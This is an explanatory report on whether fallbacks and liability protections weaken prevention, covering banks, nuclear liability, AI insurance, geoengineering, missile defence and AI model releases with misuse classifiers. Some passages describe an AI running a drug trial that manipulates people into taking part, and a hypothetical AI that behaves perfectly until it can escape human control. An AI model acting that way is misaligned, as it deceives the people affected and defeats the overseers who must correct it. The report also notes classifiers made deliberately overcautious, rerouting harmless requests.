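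After the decision, the savings banks dropped their riskiest borrowers. The average borrower's score on a standard measure of financial health improved by 7.7%, and the average loan shrank by 17.5%. The remaining customers paid interest rates 0.88 percentage points higher, although they were safer. The changes were larger at banks that had gained more from the guarantee, and a comparison group of German banks without a guarantee did not change in this way. Investors also began to demand higher interest on the savings banks' bonds as soon as the decision became public, as the lenders in the example do when they can no longer count on a rescue.

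Less risk isn't always better, though. The law required savings banks to give local firms easy access to credit, and some of the firms the banks dropped may have been worth lending to. The study measures how risky the loans were, not how much society lost when banks or borrowers failed.

The strongest result comes from the American bailout of 2008 and 2009, in which the government invested $205 billion in banks. Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, compared banks that the government approved for aid with similar banks that it turned down. Approved banks became more willing to grant mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income. They also moved into riskier company loans and securities.

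The aid raised approved banks' capital-to-asset ratio by 13.6% compared with banks that got no aid. Capital absorbs losses, but these banks' risk of default still rose by 21.4%, so by this measure the extra risk they took more than offset the added protection. Regulators could easily have missed this, because the banks chose riskier assets within categories that the official capital ratios treated alike. The published version, *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014), reaches the same conclusion.

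Some banks were approved for bailout money but never took it, and they increased their risk by about as much as the banks that did. This suggests that the banks were responding to the signal that the government would support them rather than to the cash.

The government may still have picked banks that were about to become riskier anyway. Duchin and Sosyura tried to rule this out by comparing banks in similar financial condition and by using banks' connections to members of Congress as a partly accidental reason for approval. But comparing banks can't measure effects the programme had on all of them. If it prevented a general collapse, the rejected banks benefited too.

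Deposit insurance protects savers if their bank fails, so they have little reason to check how the bank uses their money. But it can also prevent failures, because insured savers have no reason to rush to withdraw their savings during a panic, and such a rush can destroy a sound bank.

*How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu, 2012) studied 4,109 banks in 96 countries. From 2004 to 2006, banks were riskier in countries with generous deposit insurance. During the financial crisis, from 2007 to 2009, banks in those countries were safer. The extra risk before the crisis outweighed the extra safety during it.

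That average gives a calm year the same weight as a crisis year. A fallback that makes banks somewhat riskier most of the time could still be worthwhile if it prevents failures when they would do the most damage. Countries with deposit insurance also differ from other countries in ways that a study like this can only partly account for.

Bankers also seem to take more risks when they have less of their own money at stake. In nineteenth-century New England, new laws on marital property reduced how much a newly married banker stood to lose if his bank failed. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) found that banks whose managers married after such a law borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and lost more in the depression of the 1870s.

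So companies respond more strongly to protection than most drivers do. But banks are an extreme case, because they run mostly on borrowed money and can change how much risk they take within weeks by buying different assets.

### Capped liability for nuclear power

In the 1950s, American electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could ruin them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit what they would have to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the system works today:

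- Each plant must carry $500 million of private insurance.
- If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge.
- Above a total of about $16.3 billion, the industry owes nothing more, and Congress decides whether to pay the victims.

In return, the owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Other countries have similar arrangements. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), private insurance under the Paris Convention covers at least €700 million, national funds at least another €500 million, and the member states together at least €300 million more.

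The American limit on nuclear liability is high, but the damage from a bad accident could exceed it. In the 2011 Fukushima disaster, three Japanese reactors released radiation, and the damage to the public has passed $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion.

Even below the limit, the owner of a failed reactor pays very little of the public's losses. If an accident costs the public $10 billion, the insurer pays $500 million and the owners of the 95 reactors share the remaining $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. By this report's calculation, a company with one reactor would pay only 1% of the damage it caused. Sharing the cost does give the owners a reason to monitor one another.

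Without the limit on nuclear operators' liability, the industry would have to pay for more insurance, so the limit is a subsidy. Nobody knows how large it is. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated what full cover might cost from the premiums that insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and an official estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They valued the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and less after Congress raised the limit in 1988.

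Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes later corrected an error and cut the estimates by a factor of about ten. Heyes (2002), in the magazine *Regulation*, warned against trusting either version. The method assumes that insurers know the true odds of a disaster and set their premiums accordingly, but insurers don't know those odds any better than anyone else. Heyes guessed that the figure was between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the top of which is several times what American households were paying for electricity.

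There is even less evidence about safety. Heyes found almost no hard data on whether the limit makes operators less careful. In a Canadian court case about a similar law, the economist Ralph Winter testified that accidents must be more likely when operators pay only a few cents of each dollar of damage. But he could not say whether the increase was 13%, 35% or some other figure.

No American nuclear accident has used up even the first layer of insurance. The most expensive, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, led to payments of about $71 million. This record doesn't show that the liability cap is harmless, because disasters are so rare that a modest increase in their probability could go unnoticed for many decades.

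Plant operators also have other reasons to be careful. A serious accident destroys a very expensive plant, a loss the cap doesn't limit, and government inspectors can overrule an operator who wants to save money on safety. AI developers face less of this pressure. If a model helps someone commit an atrocity, the developer still has a working model, although the scandal might ruin the company.

Price-Anderson has been better at compensating people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, notes that money was available to people living near Three Mile Island by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave.

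### When a company can't pay

A company's losses are limited even without a special law, because its victims can't collect more than it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the full amount a court awards against it.

If an AI developer is worth $10 billion and its system has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. The developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. Extra testing that halved the risk would save society $500 million a year on average, but would save the developer only $50 million. If the testing cost $200 million, a developer that cared only about money would skip it, even though it would be well worth doing for society.

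Suppose the government builds emergency defences that reduce the damage such a company could cause from $100 billion to $50 billion. A disaster would still bankrupt the developer, so its expected loss would stay at $100 million. It would have no financial reason to take more risk, so the offset would be zero. It would also have no financial reason to build the defences itself.

If the defences were good enough to reduce the damage to $5 billion, the developer would survive a disaster, and its expected loss would fall to $50 million. It would then have a reason to be less careful, though expected harm would have fallen by 95% before the developer changed its behaviour. Risk compensation therefore begins, for a company that can't pay for the worst disasters, only when a fallback reduces the damage to an amount it can pay. These figures are also this report's own calculations, and they ignore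 that most managers don't want to hurt anyone, whatever the cost to the company.

The same reasoning applies to liability caps. A cap of $20 billion would make no difference to a developer worth $10 billion, while a cap of $1 billion would cut that developer's expected loss by 90%.

Evidence from industrial pollution suggests that companies respond to limits on their liability. In 1998, the US Supreme Court made it harder to force some parent companies to pay for cleaning up pollution from their subsidiaries, which are separate companies they own. The ruling changed the law only in regions where courts had previously been tougher on parent companies. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this regional difference to estimate the ruling's effect and found that toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%.

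Pollution rose because the factories spent less on controlling it, not because they produced more, so in this case the protection directly reduced prevention. Akey and Appel also found that the increase came mainly from financially weak subsidiaries, which would have been least able to pay for a cleanup themselves.

### Punishing near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a way to make AI developers care about disasters they couldn't pay for. *Your AI Breaks It?* starts with a gap in American law. Victims usually have to prove that a developer failed to take some well-established precaution. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, a developer that ran all the usual tests would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew those tests weren't good enough.

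Weil would make developers of advanced AI pay for the harm their systems cause even if they took reasonable care, as American law already does for people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. But a developer still couldn't pay for harm that exceeded its means (the judgment-proof problem), and nobody could sue after a disaster that destroyed the courts or killed everyone.

Weil would also let courts respond to near misses with punitive damages, which are payments beyond the harm done. In one of his examples, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The harm is small enough to compensate, but the system has shown that it will deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable system might have done so on a far larger scale. The court would also make the company pay for that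 larger risk.

The proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage and the developer can pay at most $10 billion. If there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, each one represents $10 billion of expected damage, which is the most the developer can pay. If there are only ten, the court would have to demand $100 billion each time, and the developer would again be judgment-proof. Weil accepts this limit and suggests that if near misses are rare, governments may need to approve AI systems before release.

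Near misses might well be rare for the most worrying kind of failure. An AI system with the goal of escaping human control might behave perfectly until it had a good chance of succeeding, so courts would have nothing to punish beforehand. Courts would also have to estimate how close a small accident came to being a huge one, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that. A company that expects to pay billions after a near miss has a strong reason to hide it.

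Fallbacks could help the scheme by stopping failures early, turning some would-be catastrophes into near misses with survivors who could sue. The developer would then have to pay for risks it could otherwise have ignored.

### Insurers, backstops and bills

Ordinary insurers have become wary of AI. In late 2025, several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

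Specialist start-ups have begun to fill gaps in AI insurance. In 2025, Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London against losses from AI tools that don't work as promised. Another, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with safety standards and audits. Such policies are much better suited to small losses, such as when a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund, than to a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer.

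Excluding AI losses from a business's insurance reduces moral hazard, because the business has to bear those losses itself and so has a reason to be careful. But its victims can then collect only what the business owns, even if insurance would have paid them more.

In November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help finance the high cost of AI chips. After heavy criticism, she said OpenAI was not seeking one. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI and that other companies would replace any that failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

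The argument was about loans, not compensation for people harmed by AI. But a guarantee would have given lenders less reason to ask whether OpenAI's plans were too risky, just as the rescue did in the bank example. Lenders may still expect a rescue despite the denials, because governments face the same commitment problem with rescues as with levees, especially if an AI company's collapse would bring down banks or vital services.

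Lawmakers have mostly left liability for AI disasters unsettled. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over errors their products make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them. To qualify, developers would have to publish information about how their systems work, and they would remain liable for recklessness. The bill, which Congress did not pass in 2025, addressed professional errors more than catastrophes.

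Attempts to make developers more accountable have also failed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks, in September 2024. The European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recounts.

That paper treats civilian nuclear power as the closest parallel to advanced AI and discusses tying a cap on liability to certification. A developer would then have a good reason to earn the certificate but little financial reason to exceed its requirements. Nuclear engineers also know much better than AI developers what a safe design looks like, so Weil thinks capped liability with detailed rules is a poor model for AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds that, in practice, insurers, companies and victims may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident".

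### Can insurers make developers safer?

Insurance doesn't have to make companies careless, because an insurer loses money when its customers cause harm. The policy memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* argues that insurers can make customers pay part of each loss, charge careful ones less, and inspect their safety work. A developer that couldn't pay for a disaster by itself might then pay a higher premium for a risky release before anything went wrong.

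This could work for frequent, moderate losses, where insurers soon learn which customers are careless. With advanced AI, they have few past claims to learn from, and the systems change faster than the data accumulate. In the memo's example, an insurer puts two AI labs in the same price category although only one tests its systems thoroughly, so the careful lab subsidises the careless one. A developer might also cut back on thorough testing and spend the money on safeguards that look impressive to an inspector.

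American banks did something similar when they bought riskier assets while improving the ratios that regulators watched. Insurers that rewarded AI developers for passing a fixed set of tests could expect the same response.

Oversight has worked better when the overseer had more power. In Anginer and colleagues' study, full deposit insurance made the banking system riskier in calm years only where supervision was weak. Strong supervisors could, for example, replace a bank's managers. Dam and Koetter likewise found that warnings to German banks did not reduce moral hazard, whereas measures aimed directly at managers did, and penalties helped somewhat. An AI insurer can raise the premium or cancel the policy, but it can't dismiss the chief executive. Its threat to cancel is strong only if the developer can't operate without insurance, and that would probably take a law making insurance mandatory.

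An insurer also has little reason to worry about damage beyond the policy's limit. If a policy pays at most $500 million, a disaster that costs $1 billion and one that costs $1 trillion are equally bad for the insurer. It will press the developer to prevent both, but it gains nothing from a fallback that reduces the larger disaster to the smaller one.

Insurers could respond by selling larger policies, but a single fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices in July 2024, one estimate put the insured losses at up to $1.5 billion. Insurers normally rely on their customers not all having losses at the same time. If most customers depend on the same few AI models, insurers may have to keep coverage limits low, which leaves the largest losses to governments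 and victims.

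## Have fallbacks for climate change and nuclear war weakened prevention?

No insurer could cover the losses from severe climate change or a nuclear war, so a useful fallback has to limit the physical damage. These two dangers are the closest precedents for an AI catastrophe, and people have argued for decades about whether fallbacks for them weaken prevention.

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for example by spraying tiny particles into the stratosphere. It would not remove the greenhouse gases that cause warming.

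Cutting emissions prevents greenhouse gases from building up, while solar geoengineering is a fallback that would cool the planet if they do. Some people fear that emissions will be cut less if cooling the planet seems possible anyway. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* traces the idea of solar geoengineering to the 1960s, but it attracted little attention until Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen called for research in 2006. According to Lin, climate experts had avoided the subject partly because they feared it would weaken emission cuts. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) still warns of "a new form of moral hazard in climate action", though risk compensation or crowding out would often be a better name for it.

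### Would fewer emission cuts be a mistake?

Reynolds argues that people exaggerate the danger that geoengineering will weaken efforts to cut emissions. The evidence for risk compensation in general is inconclusive, and early studies suggested that hearing about geoengineering might even make people keener to cut emissions. Governments also promote adaptation to a warmer climate, such as better flood defences, although this could weaken emission cuts in the same way.

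Reynolds adds that if geoengineering can partly replace emission cuts, making fewer cuts may be the right response. Suppose the world would warm by 4°C without any cuts. The cost of cuts, in trillions of dollars, is the square of the degrees of warming they prevent, and the damage is the square of the degrees that remain. Geoengineering is free and halves the warming left after the cuts. The figures in the table are invented, and the results are this report's calculations.

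| Plan | Warming prevented by cuts | Cost of cuts | Damage | Total cost | Damage if geoengineering stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No geoengineering | 2°C | $4 trillion | $4 trillion | $8 trillion | – |
| Geoengineering, same cuts | 2°C | $4 trillion | $1 trillion | $5 trillion | $4 trillion |
| Geoengineering, cheapest cuts | 0.8°C | $0.6 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $3.2 trillion | $10.2 trillion |

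With geoengineering, the cheapest plan involves much smaller emission cuts. The smaller cuts offset about half of the reduction in damage, but the world is still better off than if it had kept to its old target. People who agree that geoengineering "should not replace" emission cuts may therefore mean different things. Some want cuts to go ahead as fast as they would have without it, while others want whatever pace is best once it is available.

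The cheapest plan works only as long as the geoengineering continues. If a war or a political dispute stopped it, the damage would be more than twice as high as if nobody had ever tried it. The damage could exceed the table's figures because, as Lin explains, temperatures would rebound too quickly for people to adapt. A programme might have to run for several hundred years to avoid this rebound. Geoengineering could also disrupt the monsoons that billions of people rely on for food, and it would not stop carbon dioxide from acidifying the oceans.

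Lin thinks geoengineering would probably weaken emission cuts and that people would rely on it too much. People with health insurance use more medical care, and some evidence suggests they also look after themselves less well. Rebel groups seem to take more risks when they expect foreign armies to rescue them. But Lin also notes that better insurance for injured workers doesn't clearly lead to more injuries, perhaps because employers with poor safety records pay higher premiums.

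Lin's other reasons are psychological. People tend to be too optimistic about uncertain dangers, and they like to feel in control. Emission cuts require many countries to cooperate for decades, whereas a single country could start geoengineering on its own. When British researchers discussed the idea with the public, participants described spraying particles as "easy to switch off" and seem to have overlooked the rebound in temperature.

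Experience with adaptation can't settle the disagreement. Lin recalls that policymakers once avoided discussing adaptation for fear of distracting people from emission cuts, and now treat it as essential. But SRM360's *Facts and Myths* points out that nobody knows whether the growing attention to adaptation has reduced emission cuts, because we can't observe what would have happened without it.

### What happens when people hear about geoengineering

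Researchers can't run a real geoengineering programme as an experiment, so most have tested how ordinary people react to the idea. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, ran one of the more careful studies, with 2,284 Americans. Every participant read short texts about abortion and gene editing, which helped hide the study's purpose, and one other text. That text was about solar geoengineering for one group, ordinary ways to cut emissions for another, and racism for the rest.

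Participants earned up to 30 pence for answering questions about the texts, and could then give the money to a climate charity or one of two other charities, or keep it. The researchers also recorded who clicked a link to a climate petition, and asked participants how strongly they supported a carbon tax.

| Text | Participants | Gave to the climate charity | Clicked on the climate petition | Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) |
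|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | 910 | 15.4% | 15.3% | 3.71 |
| Cutting emissions | 678 | 14.3% | 16.2% | 3.81 |
| Racism | 696 | 14.8% | 15.8% | 3.80 |

Reading about geoengineering had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo could also rule out a change of more than about 5 percentage points in the share of people who gave to the climate charity. But only about 15% gave, so their results are still compatible with a fall of about a third in the number of donors.

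In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner used a much larger sample. They showed Facebook advertisements for an American environmental group to about 340,000 people in three experiments. The first compared advertisements about cutting emissions with similar ones about solar geoengineering. Presenting geoengineering as part of a sensible climate policy made no significant difference to how many people "liked" the group's page.

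The second experiment, which asked people to sign up for the group's newsletter, was less reassuring. Among liberals, 2.06% signed up after seeing an advertisement about emission cuts, but only 1.25% after one that presented geoengineering as a substitute for cuts. That advertisement asked people to support geoengineering work, so those who ignored it hadn't necessarily lost interest in cutting emissions. But only 0.89% of liberals signed up after another advertisement that asked them to support emission cuts and not let geoengineering distract them. Moderates also signed up less often after both geoengineering advertisements, while conservatives showed no significant change.

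When Merk and Wagner used the same messages to ask for "likes" instead of newsletter sign-ups, liberals responded about equally to all three. The drop in sign-ups is large enough to take seriously, but it may be a reaction to a longer or less familiar advertisement. Clicking on an advertisement is also very different from supporting a climate law.

*Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) measured something closer to policy, support for emission cuts. The study gave some of its 2,509 US participants balanced information about geoengineering and found no average change in that support. Support may even have risen among people who were initially less keen on cuts. The information also tended to make people see climate change as a daunting problem that the world can't solve without cutting emissions.

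### Games with a fallback

Because reading about a fallback is different from having one, several researchers have designed games in which players can use geoengineering to protect their own money.

In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (2022), Cherry, Kroll and colleagues recruited 120 students to play in groups of three. Each player received 100 units of money per round and chose how much to invest in emission cuts, which reduced everyone's losses from a coming disaster. For the first five rounds, all groups played the same game, and players invested about 48 units each. After that, some players could also use free but imperfect geoengineering if the cuts fell short. They invested 41.0 units on average, compared with 32.6 among players without it.

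Players who had geoengineering as a fallback did about 26% more prevention than those without it, possibly because they were afraid of it. They wanted different amounts of geoengineering, but the highest amount anyone chose applied to the whole group, and too much was harmful. On average, groups ended up with about 25% more geoengineering than was best for them. Cutting emissions was a way to limit the damage another player could do with it.

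Later games support this explanation. In *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023), the fallback was a gamble that either prevented all the damage or cost everyone in the group all their remaining money. This option led players to invest more in emission cuts in most versions of the game, but not significantly more when the chance of a bad outcome was only 10%. In *Climate Intervention and Mitigation* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2026), players again generally invested more when they had a fallback, but less as it became more effective and reliable. The players with the most to gain from the fallback tended to invest less.

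These results give little reassurance about AI. Nobody fears a tool that restores a server to its state an hour earlier, so a developer has no reason to work harder on prevention just to avoid using it. If the games are a guide, better fallbacks are more likely to weaken prevention.

But players don't always do less to prevent a disaster when they have a harmless fallback. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022), groups of five faced a simulated climate disaster. Four citizens each had 100 tokens, worth a cent apiece, and decided how many to contribute to preventing it. The fifth player, a policymaker, could use geoengineering at no cost, and it would either solve the whole problem or do nothing. *Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024) explains that the experiment left out side effects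 to give moral hazard its best chance of appearing.

Citizens in the game kept contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop, and this fear of moral hazard led them to withhold geoengineering even though using it would have made everyone better off. Someone who refused to fund AI fallbacks because developers might become careless could make the same mistake. However, the game is weak evidence about what an AI company would do, because the citizens had only a dollar each at stake and no rivals to beat.

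### Does public opinion matter?

Antoan and colleagues concluded that worries about moral hazard should not discourage research on geoengineering, as long as the public hears realistic messages about it. Olaf Corry, who studies climate politics, objected in an online discussion that this assumes public opinion decides climate policy. Corry pointed out that most Americans already want faster emission cuts, but that this hasn't been enough to produce them, and expects elites to have even more control over decisions about geoengineering.

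The climate scientist Mike MacCracken replied that solar and wind power are now the cheapest sources of electricity, so countries are unlikely to return to coal and oil. If he is right, geoengineering would do little to increase fossil-fuel use. Corry answered that oil and gas still earn high profits, that companies have already invested huge sums in fossil-fuel equipment, and that fossil-fuel lobbyists are more powerful than renewable-energy lobbyists.

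Merk and Wagner also acknowledge that policymakers and vested interests may matter more than the public. In an earlier essay, Wagner and Merk called the crowding out of emission cuts "clearly real" and predicted that vested interests would use geoengineering as another excuse for doing too little. Their Facebook experiments found little effect on the public but didn't test that prediction.

Some companies may also profit from the fallback. Stardust Solutions, a start-up founded in 2023, planned to begin releasing reflective particles from aircraft in 2026, according to *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, a page by Geoengineering Monitor, which campaigns against the technology. A company that sells cooling will probably find more customers if governments fail to cut emissions.

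There is less evidence about governments than about the public. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, by Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the case of Britain. In 2009, the Royal Society, the country's national academy of sciences, published a major report on geoengineering that recommended spending £100 million on research. Parliament held an inquiry, and the government funded three projects, which ended in 2014. Even so, in 2019 Britain became the first major economy to set a legally binding target of net zero emissions, and by 2021 its emissions had fallen by more than 30% since the report.

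Bodansky and Parker accept that nobody knows what Britain would have done if its leaders had never heard of geoengineering. The government also never had a working fallback, only a report on what one might look like, whereas an AI developer deciding whether to release a model may already have a working shutdown or rollback system.

They also describe a case in which research made people less likely to rely on a fallback. In 1988, scientists proposed adding iron to the ocean so that algae would grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Critics worried that even safe experiments would distract people from cutting emissions. But more than a dozen field experiments cast doubt on how well the method worked and raised concerns about side effects, and policymakers largely lost interest. Without the experiments, a government might have kept believing in a fallback that didn't work. Testing a shutdown system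 for AI could help in the same way if it revealed that the system often failed.

AI developers are more like the governments and companies in this dispute than like the members of the public in the experiments, so we can't infer much about how developers would behave from studies in which ordinary Americans went on supporting emission cuts. Those studies are more useful for predicting whether voters would keep supporting AI regulation after hearing about a fallback, and their results are mildly reassuring.

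### Missile defence and shelters

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both tried to limit the damage from a nuclear attack. Missile defence was meant to shoot down incoming warheads, and civil defence gave people shelters and evacuation plans. If the start of a nuclear war counts as the failure, both are fallbacks. In 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for more fallout shelters, which he described as a form of insurance.

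Critics argued that protecting people from nuclear war could make it more likely. Each side held back largely because the other could destroy it in return, even after a surprise attack. A leader who expected most of the population to survive might take more risks in a crisis. Preparations could also alarm the other side. If one country suddenly evacuated its cities, its rival might conclude that an attack was coming and strike first.

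Missile defence caused particular concern because even a weak system could help a country that attacked first. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack would destroy 90% of the victim's warheads before it could use them. One country builds a defence that can stop 80 warheads. The table shows how many warheads would hit that country. The figures are invented, and the calculations are this report's own.

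| Who attacks first | No defence | Defence | Defence, and the rival builds 800 more warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival | 1,000 | 920 | 1,720 |
| The country with the defence | 100 | 20 | 100 |

The defence makes little difference if the rival attacks first with everything it has. But if the defended country attacked first, only 20 warheads would hit it in retaliation instead of 100, and its leaders might think they could survive that. The rival would then have reason to fear a surprise attack. To be sure that 100 warheads could still get through after such an attack, it would need 800 more, since the attack would destroy nine out of ten. If the rival built them and then attacked first, 72% more warheads would hit the defended country than if it had never built the defence.

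Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made a similar argument in 1967, warning that if the United States built a large missile defence, the Soviet Union would build enough new weapons to cancel it out. Countries did react to each other's defences this way. The United States put several warheads on each missile partly to overwhelm Soviet defences, and Britain spent about £1 billion on the Chevaline project to get its warheads past the interceptors around Moscow.

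In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors per site. They reduced the limit to one site each in 1974. In the treaty's preamble, both governments reasoned that limiting missile defence would help curb the race in offensive weapons and make nuclear war less likely. They gave up most of a fallback because they feared how they would respond to it. The choice was easier because the defences were expensive and didn't work very well.

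It is hard to tell whether they were right. The superpowers went on adding warheads for years after the treaty, so limiting defences wasn't enough to stop the arms race. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, and in 2018 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, presented new nuclear weapons as a response. But both countries had far fewer warheads in 2018 than in 2002. No nuclear war occurred with or without the treaty, so we can't compare how likely one was.

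The closest parallel for AI involves rival states rather than companies. A country that had protected its own power grid and hospitals against AI-assisted attacks might launch such attacks more freely, and its rivals might respond by developing more destructive ones. A fallback that protects both sides equally, such as a vaccine design anyone can use, gives neither side this advantage, but it could still make both less afraid of an accident.

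It also matters whether the protected people are the ones who create the risk. Switzerland has built enough shelters for its whole population, but it has no nuclear weapons, so the shelters can't make its leaders more willing to start a nuclear war. Similarly, a small country's plans for coping with an AI disaster probably have little influence on AI companies based elsewhere.

### Feeding people after a nuclear war

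Smoke from burning cities could block the sun for years after a large nuclear war, causing a nuclear winter. Harvests would fail, including in countries that no missile had hit. By one estimate, about 90% of the war's survivors would then die if the world had only its current food stores. Some researchers therefore want to prepare foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

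Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, estimated how much of the benefit of a resilient food plan would be lost to moral hazard. They thought leaders deciding whether to go to war were unlikely to pay much attention to starvation in countries they weren't attacking. But a food plan might lead governments to keep larger nuclear arsenals, since fear of nuclear winter had probably helped to shrink them. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev cited studies of nuclear winter as one reason for his cuts.

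The calculation has four steps:

1. Nuclear arsenals shrank by about 20% while the Cold War was still going on.
2. The potential damage fell by only about 10%, because the least important targets would be the first to go.
3. The discovery of nuclear winter had raised the expected death toll from hundreds of millions to billions, an increase of roughly 1,000%.
4. Dividing 10% by 1,000% gives 0.01, so Denkenberger and colleagues assume that a food plan would lose about 1% of its benefit.

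They calculate whether the plan is worth its cost under two sets of assumptions. The average loss is 4% in one set, to allow for errors in this reasoning, and 0.4% in the other, because the Soviet Union was also running out of money and might have cut its arsenal anyway.

The 1% figure fits this report's definition of an offset. Suppose a food plan cuts the death toll by 90%, and arsenals then grow back to their old size, raising potential damage by 11%. The death toll is then 11.1% of what it would have been without the plan, rather than 10%. By this report's calculation, the offset is 1.2%. The same history implies a larger offset for a less effective plan. If each proportional change in the expected death toll has the same effect on arsenals, a plan that cut the toll by 30% would have an offset of nearly 4%.

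When the estimate came up in an online debate, a critic replied that no such number can be known. We don't know how much of the fall in arsenals was due to fear of nuclear winter, or how governments in the 1980s would have acted if they had also had a food plan. The critic also thought that fear of nuclear winter might restrain leaders during a crisis, perhaps without their realizing it. If so, a food plan could make war more likely, an effect the 1% figure leaves out.

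This omission is the most serious weakness of the estimate. In Denkenberger and colleagues' models, the chance of a full-scale nuclear war is about 0.6% a year, and in one model a plan costing about $100 million would remove about 30% of the long-term loss. By the break-even rule, the yearly chance of war would have to rise to about 0.86% to cancel that benefit. Leaders seem unlikely to respond so strongly to a plan for growing mushrooms and seaweed. But if they did, nobody could detect the change, because a century could easily pass without a nuclear war at either rate.

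The critic's objection applies even more strongly to AI. Researchers know how large nuclear arsenals were before and after the discovery of nuclear winter, but AI has had no comparable discovery that suddenly raised the expected damage from a disaster. As a result, researchers can't yet measure how much such a discovery would make developers hold back.

The critic did accept that food plans could still be worthwhile if their benefits were large enough to hold up under very different assumptions. They might be, partly because the same foods would save lives after a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, which no leader can make more likely by being reckless. Some fallbacks for AI have the same advantage. The capacity to make vaccines quickly would save lives in a natural pandemic even if every AI developer responded to that capacity by dropping its filters against questions about pathogens.

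## Have AI developers used safeguards to release more dangerous systems?

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, withheld a powerful new model from the public because it didn't yet have good enough safeguards. Two months later, with better safeguards, it released a similar model. By the end of November it had paused further releases because its safeguards weren't ready for the next models. Anthropic explained each decision, so the case shows unusually clearly how a developer's safeguards affect what it releases.

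### From withholding to release

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It could help defenders repair those flaws or help criminals break in. In its safety report on the model, Anthropic attributed the decision to a "large increase in capabilities". The company gave access only to a small group of cyberdefenders and companies that run critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

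Anthropic still wanted the public to have models this capable. In the announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic said it first needed safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and would test them on a less risky model. In a later update, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it said it was working "as quickly as we can" towards a general release. To its knowledge, no developer yet had the safeguards this required.

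On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards removed. Anthropic judged Fable's safeguards "robust enough for a general release" (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The new models cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview.

Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check each exchange for signs of misuse. They look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told.

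In the early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Many of the flagged requests were harmless, because Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers overcautious. For example, it sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. It did so because its priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could", and a more precise filter would presumably have taken longer to build.

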